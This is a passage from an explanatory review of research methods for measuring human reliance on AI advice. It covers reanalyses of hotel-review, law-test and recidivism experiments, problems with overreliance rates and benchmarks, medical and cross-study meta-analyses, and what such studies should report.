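Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, including Lai and Tan's study of genuine and fake hotel reviews, in which the machine was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. In every condition with a machine prediction, people did worse than the machine alone. The benchmark was only slightly higher than the baseline, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from people's answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together.

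The framework also distinguished two conditions with similar reliance losses. Discrimination loss was smaller when people knew the machine's accuracy than when they saw a heatmap of influential words. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people tell when the machine was more likely than they were to be right. The stated accuracy was the same for every review, so it couldn't show which predictions were wrong, but it may have led people to overrule the machine only when they felt sure. This result calls for caution because the available gain was small. If people and the machine erred independently, at least one of them would be right about 94% of the time, only 7 points above the machine alone. A one-point difference in accuracy would then change the losses by about 15 percentage points.

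The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used law school admission test questions with four possible answers. The researchers made the AI about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve results further. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the researchers suspected that the explanations had caused overreliance.

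Guo and colleagues agree that people accepted too much advice in every condition, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions, and people achieved only a small part of the possible gain. A warning to trust the AI less would therefore help little, while information about when the AI tends to be right could help more. The number of options may explain part of this result. With four possible answers, a person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, so accepting the AI's answer raises the reliance level without lowering performance.

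In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others answered before seeing it. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may bring people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose the right cases to rely on the AI.

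Guo and colleagues also report that people scored higher when they gave a probability of arrest than when they answered yes or no. Much of this difference could come from the scoring. The score was 1 minus the squared error, so someone who answered 50% for every defendant would score 0.75. Someone answering yes or no would have to be right 75% of the time to match that.

### What the framework requires

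The framework requires the answer each person would have given alone, and Guo and colleagues assume that people make their own prediction before they see the AI's. But in the experiments by Lai and Tan and by Bansal and colleagues, a separate group worked without advice. The reanalyses therefore treat a person's own answer as a draw from that group's answers to the same question.

Borrowed answers can make people seem more reliant than they are. Someone might ignore the AI and be right about half the time on a two-option task. When the borrowed answer disagrees with the AI's, this person's real answer will still match the AI's about half the time by coincidence. Their measured reliance could be close to 50%, although their true reliance is zero.

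The benchmark raises a harder problem. To calculate it, researchers must estimate how likely the AI is to be right in each situation, and they can do this only if similar situations recur. When every case is a different text, each appears to have a certain outcome, and the ideal decision-maker seems to know every answer. Guo and colleagues call this overfitting. In the example with 100 cases, the benchmark would rise from 84 to 94, because the ideal decision-maker would now be right in all 40 disagreements:

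| | Reliance loss, two kinds of case | Discrimination loss, two kinds of case | Reliance loss, every case unique | Discrimination loss, every case unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 50% | 25% | 44% | 44% |
| Participant B | 0% | 100% | 11% | 89% |

The appropriate reliance level also rises from 50% to 55%, because the AI happened to be right in 22 of the 40 disagreements. Participant B, whose level was exactly right, now appears to underrely. Overfitting the benchmark brings back the problem that Fok and Weld described, because people are again judged by outcomes they couldn't have known.

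Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a second, lower estimate. A program groups similar cases, and the ideal decision-maker knows only which group a case belongs to. They choose the number of groups by checking the results on data they set aside. Their main conclusions about all three experiments held with both estimates, so overfitting is less likely to have produced them.

More data would not fully solve the problem for questions with a fixed answer. An ideal decision-maker who fully understood a law school question would know the right answer. Some of the discrimination loss in Bansal and colleagues' experiment may therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than a failure to judge the advice.

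Researchers can reasonably hold people to a standard they can't reach, provided they don't treat the gap as a sign of irrationality. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) defends such standards as points of comparison, not descriptions of how people think. But Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can blame a loss on bias only if participants had the information a rational person would need. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also says that a definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information people have when they decide. Participants who never learned how accurate the AI was, or where it fails, could not have met the standard however well they reasoned.

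The benchmark also assumes that people choose between their own first answer and the AI's. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that people working with an AI may settle on an answer that neither had first proposed. Someone who notices a disagreement, thinks again and finds a third, correct answer could in principle beat the benchmark.

### The benchmark depends on the cases too

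Scaling losses by the available gain does not make them independent of the cases. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, the AI was right on 80 of 100 and people on 75, so the baseline was 80 wherever the errors fell. But the best achievable score varied widely:

| AI's errors | Baseline | Benchmark | Available gain | Total loss for someone 3 points below the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
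| All on easy cases | 80% | 97.5% | 17.5 points | 17% |
| Spread evenly | 80% | 87.5% | 7.5 points | 40% |
| All on hard cases | 80% | 80% | 0 points | undefined |

The same 3-point shortfall looks small in one row and large in the next. In the last row, there is nothing to gain by combining the answers, so calculating the losses would require dividing by zero.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. An ideal user gains more from a more capable AI, and less from one whose information overlaps with their own. Experts also gain less than novices from the same AI. A benchmark is therefore specific to the people, AI and cases involved. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) goes further by measuring how much useful information people or the AI leave unused, which could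 show researchers where there is room to improve.

### The case for simple rates

The next table shows how the main scores handle each influence:

| Influence | Overreliance rate | RAIR and RSR | d' | Reliance and discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that the AI merely confirms | Included | Left out | Left out | Same effect on the person's score, baseline and benchmark |
| General willingness to accept advice | Included | Included | Separated as c, given equal variance | Separated as the reliance level, but affects both losses |
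| The AI's overall accuracy | Affects it through willingness | Affects them through willingness | Little effect, given equal variance | Changes the baseline and benchmark |
| Which cases the AI gets wrong | Affects it | Affects them | Affects it | Affects them |
| Data needed | Final answers | First and final answers | First and final answers, ideally graded | Independent answers, the value of each outcome and recurring kinds of case |

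The corrected scores need more data and more assumptions than the overreliance rate, and they are harder to explain. A hospital can more easily act on a finding that its staff accepted 18 of 24 faulty recommendations than on a discrimination loss of 25%.

The simple count is also a natural result for a safety test to report. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, by Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, proposes exercises that organisations could use to find out whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. Such a drill most directly measures how many mistakes get through. But the paper defines overreliance as trusting the advice when one would have made a better decision alone. To show overreliance, an organisation would also have to know how well its staff do without the AI.

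*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends keeping the two kinds of error separate, which also lets readers decide how much each mistake matters. Participant A accepted 18 wrong answers and rejected 4 right ones, while Participant B accepted 14 and rejected 10. A has the better overall accuracy, but B does less harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Guo and colleagues' framework can include the harm from each kind of error, but only if the researchers know it when they calculate the scores.

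## Can reliance scores from different studies be compared?

Suppose that study A reports an overreliance rate of 46% and study B reports 55%. Before seeing the advice, participants in A were right on 90% of the cases the AI got wrong, and they gave way in 40% of the disagreements that followed. Participants in B were right on only 50% of such cases, but gave way in 10% of disagreements:

A: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46%

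B: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 55%

B has the higher rate, even though people in B changed their minds only a quarter as often as people in A when wrong advice contradicted them. People switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice in 36% of all AI-error trials in A and 5% in B. A reader who saw only the two rates would think people in B were more easily misled.

### How much do the studies differ?

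The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used tasks as different as classifying leaves, prescribing drugs and approving loans. Twenty of them recruited laypeople or online crowd workers. The average number of participants per study was 309, with a standard deviation of 274.

Many of these studies have no reliance score in common. According to the review's list of measures, all but one of the studies report an overreliance rate or RAIR, but only two report both. Only one reports both an overreliance rate and RSR.

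Raees and Papangelis recommend standardising the measures. This would help, but studies A and B already use the same measure. A reader also needs to know how often the AI was right, how often people were right without it, and how many AI errors each person saw. The review's summary tables don't include these figures, so they have to come from the individual papers. Here they are for five experiments:

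| Experiment | Answer options | AI right, as displayed | People right without AI | AI errors per person | Overreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | about 10 | 75% | 42% (49% on the AI's errors) | 3 per interface | 64% or 48%, depending on the interface |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | 4 | 80% | 83.5% in pilot studies | 6 of 30, or 3 of 15 on hard mazes | shown in graphs |
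| Schemmer and colleagues, hotel reviews | 2 | 50% | 55% | 8 of 16 | about 60% or 63%, estimated from RSR |
| Papenmeier and colleagues, sentence labels | 2 | 73% | about 75% (50% to 100% on the AI's errors) | 8 of 30 | 1%, 50% or 64%, estimated, depending on error placement |
| Chen and colleagues, tutors' praise | 2 | 80% | about 70% (46% to 48% on the AI's errors) | 4 of 20 | 66% for tutors, 76% for the online group |

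The rates range from 1% to 76%. Papenmeier and colleagues produced rates across most of that range in one experiment by changing only which sentences contained the errors.

The meal experiment comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. When the simulated AI was wrong, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, in which they had to click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

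When Buçinca and colleagues counted only the choice of ingredient to remove, the overreliance rate was 64% with immediate explanations and 48% with the other designs, a significant difference. The rates fell to 30% and 26% when they counted the whole answer, including the replacement, and the difference was no longer significant. One experiment can therefore give two very different overreliance rates to compare with other studies.

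The meals and tutors' praise tasks give a real example of the reversal between studies A and B. The rate for the meals with immediate explanations (64%) is lower than the rate for Chen and colleagues' online group (76%). But on the meals where the AI was wrong, people working alone picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people with immediate explanations did so 8% of the time. The people with explanations lost about 84% of the right answers they would have given alone, compared with an estimated 47% for the online group.

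This estimate is rough because it compares different people, but the gap is large. The reversal happened mainly because the meal task had about ten options, so many of the participants' wrong answers differed from the AI's and didn't count as overreliance.

Checking the original papers also matters because reviews can simplify the designs. Raees and Papangelis class the meal experiment as a two-option task, although participants chose from about ten ingredients. They also list both the meal and maze experiments as multi-step studies, but only one of the meal designs asked for an answer before the advice, and the maze experiment showed the suggestion and the maze together.

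### Pooling studies of medical advice

A meta-analysis pools results from several studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) report a meta-analysis of six experiments from their own research programme. The experiments ran between 2021 and 2025 and included more than 300 medical professionals. In each experiment, participants made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one.

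These studies are easier to combine than most because the first diagnoses are available. The table gives the share of disagreements in which people switched to the AI's diagnosis. The estimates of f_w and f_c come from the published log-odds ratios and are approximate.

| Diagnostic task | Cases | AI accuracy | Switched, all disagreements | f_w | f_c | "Appropriate reliance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
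| Knee MRI | 120 | 80% | 13% | 11% | 14% | 27% |
| Spinal X-rays | 12 | 78% | 44% | 12% | 79% | 39% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 20 | not stated | 32% | 18% | 45% | 17% |
| Bleeding, endoscopy | 30 | 80% | 30% | 17% | 40% | 30% |
| Inflammation, endoscopy | 30 | 80% | 26% | 15% | 33% | 26% |
| Colitis, endoscopy | 30 | 80% | 27% | 23% | 31% | 35% |

People accepted wrong advice at broadly similar rates across the studies, but they accepted right advice anywhere from 14% to 79% of the time. The 79% figure comes from only seven specialists and is very uncertain. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that clinicians fail to use good advice more often than they follow bad advice, and five of the six studies fit that conclusion.

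Their pooled results imply that f_w is about 14% to 18% and f_c about 33% to 36%. These are ranges because the paper's text and summary table give different pooled values. Berger and colleagues' ten datasets gave similar averages of 20% and 34%. But an average f_c of about a third doesn't predict f_c well for either the knee scans or the spinal X-rays.

The last column is harder to compare. Cabitza and colleagues define appropriate reliance as a share of all cases. They count every case where the person gave a right final answer after wrong advice, or corrected a mistake because of the AI's right advice. When the AI confirms a right diagnosis, the case counts only if the person becomes more confident, and when the person and the AI are both wrong, it counts only if the person becomes less confident.

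The score therefore depends on how often people and the AI disagree. Suppose a clinician and an AI are each right 90% of the time on a two-option task and err independently, so they disagree in 18% of cases. If the clinician settles every disagreement correctly and is equally confident after agreements, the score is 18%, which is "insufficient" on the paper's scale. If both are right 60% of the time, they disagree in 48% of cases, and the same perfect judgment gives a score of 48%, which is "good".

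Across the six studies, the AI contradicted the first diagnosis in 27% of cases. The pooled score of 28%, which counts as "poor" on the scale, is therefore weak evidence that clinicians used the advice badly.

The meta-analysis allows the true result to differ between studies, but it doesn't adjust for the reasons they differ, such as how often clinicians were right on the cases the AI got wrong and how researchers picked the cases. For example, a radiologist chose the knee scans to represent challenging cases. For appropriate reliance, about 90% of the variation between studies comes from something other than sampling error. Cabitza and colleagues see this variety as a strength because it covers many realistic settings. The variety makes the general pattern more credible, but a hospital can't use the pooled figure to predict its own results.

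### Pooling final performance

The largest meta-analyses measure how well people and AI perform together rather than how much people rely on AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

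Unlike the analysis of medical studies, this one examines the relative skill of people and AI. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

Some of this pattern would appear even if people treated advice identically in every study. Suppose the AI is right 73% of the time on a two-option task, errors are independent, and people switch at Berger and colleagues' average rates. People who are right 55% of the time on their own would reach 63% with advice, 10 points below the AI, while those who are right 81% on their own would stay at about 81%, 8 points above it.

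An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used an AI with 73% accuracy on both fake hotel reviews and bird photographs. With its help, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 69% on the reviews and from 81% to 90% on the birds. If the bird task also had two options and independent errors, participants must have accepted at least 65% of the correct advice that contradicted them, even if they accepted no wrong advice. This improvement is much better than the average rates would produce, so the suggestion about better judgment may well be right for the bird task.

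Vaccaro and colleagues point out that some studies measured accuracy on 500 different images and others on 15, and that their weights don't allow for this. The number of cases can also change g. Suppose average accuracy is 75% and people's true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points. If each person judges 15 images, chance raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 12 points, and an improvement of 5 points gives a g of 0.4. If each person judges 500, the standard deviation is little more than 5 points, and the same improvement gives a g of 0.9.

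The researchers have since built a self-updating version of their analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which uses AI agents to find papers, screen them and extract the results. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

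The second figure is lower than the −0.23 of 2024, but this doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI. The 95% intervals overlap (−0.52 to −0.18 and −0.39 to −0.07), the tasks are different, and a better AI is harder for a person and AI together to beat. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used in this comparison, because the other experiments didn't report how the AI performed alone.

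The two analyses also disagree about explanations. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between experiments with and without AI explanations, while *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such differences may come from other features of the experiments that used explanations. Neither analysis shows how often people accepted wrong advice.

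### Which comparisons hold up?

Reliance scores are safest to compare between randomly assigned groups in one experiment that see the same cases with the same advice. Starting accuracy and the placement of AI errors are then the same on average, so a difference in the overreliance rate comes from the interface or from chance. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, people accepted 60.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 62.3% with them. The difference was not significant, and the results are consistent with explanations raising acceptance by up to about 8 points or lowering it by up to about 4.

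Even when two groups see the same cases, their reliance scores may not be comparable if the groups weren't formed at random. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance when a highlighted path explained the AI's answer than when written directions did. Both groups were given the same mazes, but the researchers recruited the group with written directions separately, after the first experiment, so the people in the two groups may have differed.

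Comparing levels across tasks is much less safe. The difference between a rate of 40% on mazes and 60% on loan decisions could come from different starting accuracy, a different number of options or different errors. Comparing models has the same problem even on one set of cases, because each model gets different cases wrong. Comparisons across years usually combine all these differences, because researchers change both the tasks and the models. The public also gains experience with AI over that time.

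To find out whether people's reliance on AI has changed, researchers could show new participants an old set of cases with the old advice. They would also have to measure accuracy before the advice is shown again, since people may have become better or worse at the task. The benchmark tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues call for could be used for this. However, a fixed set of AI errors would gradually stop resembling the errors of current models, so the results would measure changes in people and not the risks of current AI.

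Changes in reliance measured within experiments are easier to compare across studies than levels of reliance, but only if the experiments tested the same intervention. Raees and Papangelis count 7 studies in which an intervention improved reliance, 5 in which it made reliance worse and 6 with no clear effect. These results needn't conflict, because the interventions varied so much.

The term "explanation" covers several quite different aids. In the maze experiments, the path to a wrong exit always crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. When the screen marked the part of the path after the wall in blue, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. Explanations from a language model don't always expose mistakes in this way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that they made people accept more answers, including wrong ones,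 although inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce this effect. Links to sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. An average effect of "explanations" would combine aids that expose errors with aids that make errors more persuasive.

### The same interface with different cases

Even a sound randomised experiment may give a result that applies only to its own mix of cases. Suppose that a new interface makes people more careful on hard cases and slightly less careful on easy ones. On hard cases, it cuts f_w from 0.40 to 0.20. On easy cases, it raises f_w from 0.10 to 0.15. Starting accuracy is 55% on hard cases and 95% on easy ones, as in earlier examples. Three research teams test the interface with different shares of the AI's errors on hard cases:

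| AI errors on hard cases | Overreliance, old interface | Overreliance, new interface | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.8% | 22.9% | +3.2 points |
| 50% | 40.8% | 37.6% | −3.1 points |
| 90% | 61.8% | 52.3% | −9.4 points |

The first team would conclude that the interface increases overreliance, and the third would conclude that it reduces overreliance considerably. Each would be right about its own cases. A meta-analysis of the three studies would find a reduction of about 3 points and a lot of unexplained variation.

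If the three teams published separate results for easy and hard cases, their results would agree: a rise of about 5 points on easy cases and a fall of 11 on hard ones. Anyone planning to use the interface could then reweight these effects to match their own AI's errors. The maze experiments are useful because Vasconcelos and colleagues reported the effect of explanations separately for each level of difficulty.

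### What should a study report?

The most useful addition is often a single number. In a two-option task, a reader who knows starting accuracy on the AI's errors can recover the switch rate from the overreliance rate:

f_w = 1 − (1 − overreliance rate) ÷ h_w

For study A this gives 1 − 0.54 ÷ 0.90, or 40%, and for study B it gives 1 − 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 10%. The misleading comparison at the start of this section would then be easy to correct. Other figures are needed for other uses:

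| What to report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Displayed accuracy, and the AI's accuracy on an ordinary set of cases | Estimate final accuracy in normal use |
| Starting accuracy, separately for right and wrong advice | Separate switching from mistakes people would have made anyway |
| How researchers chose or made the AI's errors | Judge whether the errors resemble real ones |
| AI errors per person, and different AI errors in the whole study | Judge how precise the scores are for individuals and for new cases |
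| Results for each case | Recalculate any score and reweight for a different mix of cases |

Studies should also give the counts behind every percentage, so that readers can see which trials the researchers included. Rules for excluding participants can also affect the results. Buçinca and colleagues dropped 49 of their 260 participants because they had often chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate. This was reasonable, but those people had got every answer wrong, so keeping them would have lowered the measured starting accuracy.

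Sequential experiments already collect the data needed to calculate starting accuracy. Concurrent experiments need a separate group who see the same cases without advice, and the group must be large enough to measure accuracy on each case. Vasconcelos and colleagues screened their mazes with six people. If 90% of people can solve a maze, there is a 53% chance that all six will, so six people are too few to reliably distinguish an easy maze from a moderately hard one. With 30 people, the standard error for accuracy on a typical case would be about 8 percentage points.

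Researchers would do best to publish the results for each case as a table with one row per decision. Each row would give anonymous codes for the participant and the case, the interface, the position in the session, the right answer, the AI's answer and the participant's first and final answers. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a shared public store for such data, along with the AI's outputs and the experiment's code. Berger and colleagues and Guo and colleagues could reanalyse earlier experiments only because they had data this detailed.

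Researchers can't always publish all their data. A hospital may be unable to release its scans, and in a study of seven specialists, colleagues might recognise one from a pattern of answers. Researchers can still publish, for each case, how often people were right without advice, whether the AI was right, and how often people accepted its answer. Readers can use these figures to calculate the overreliance and underreliance rates for a different mix of the same cases.
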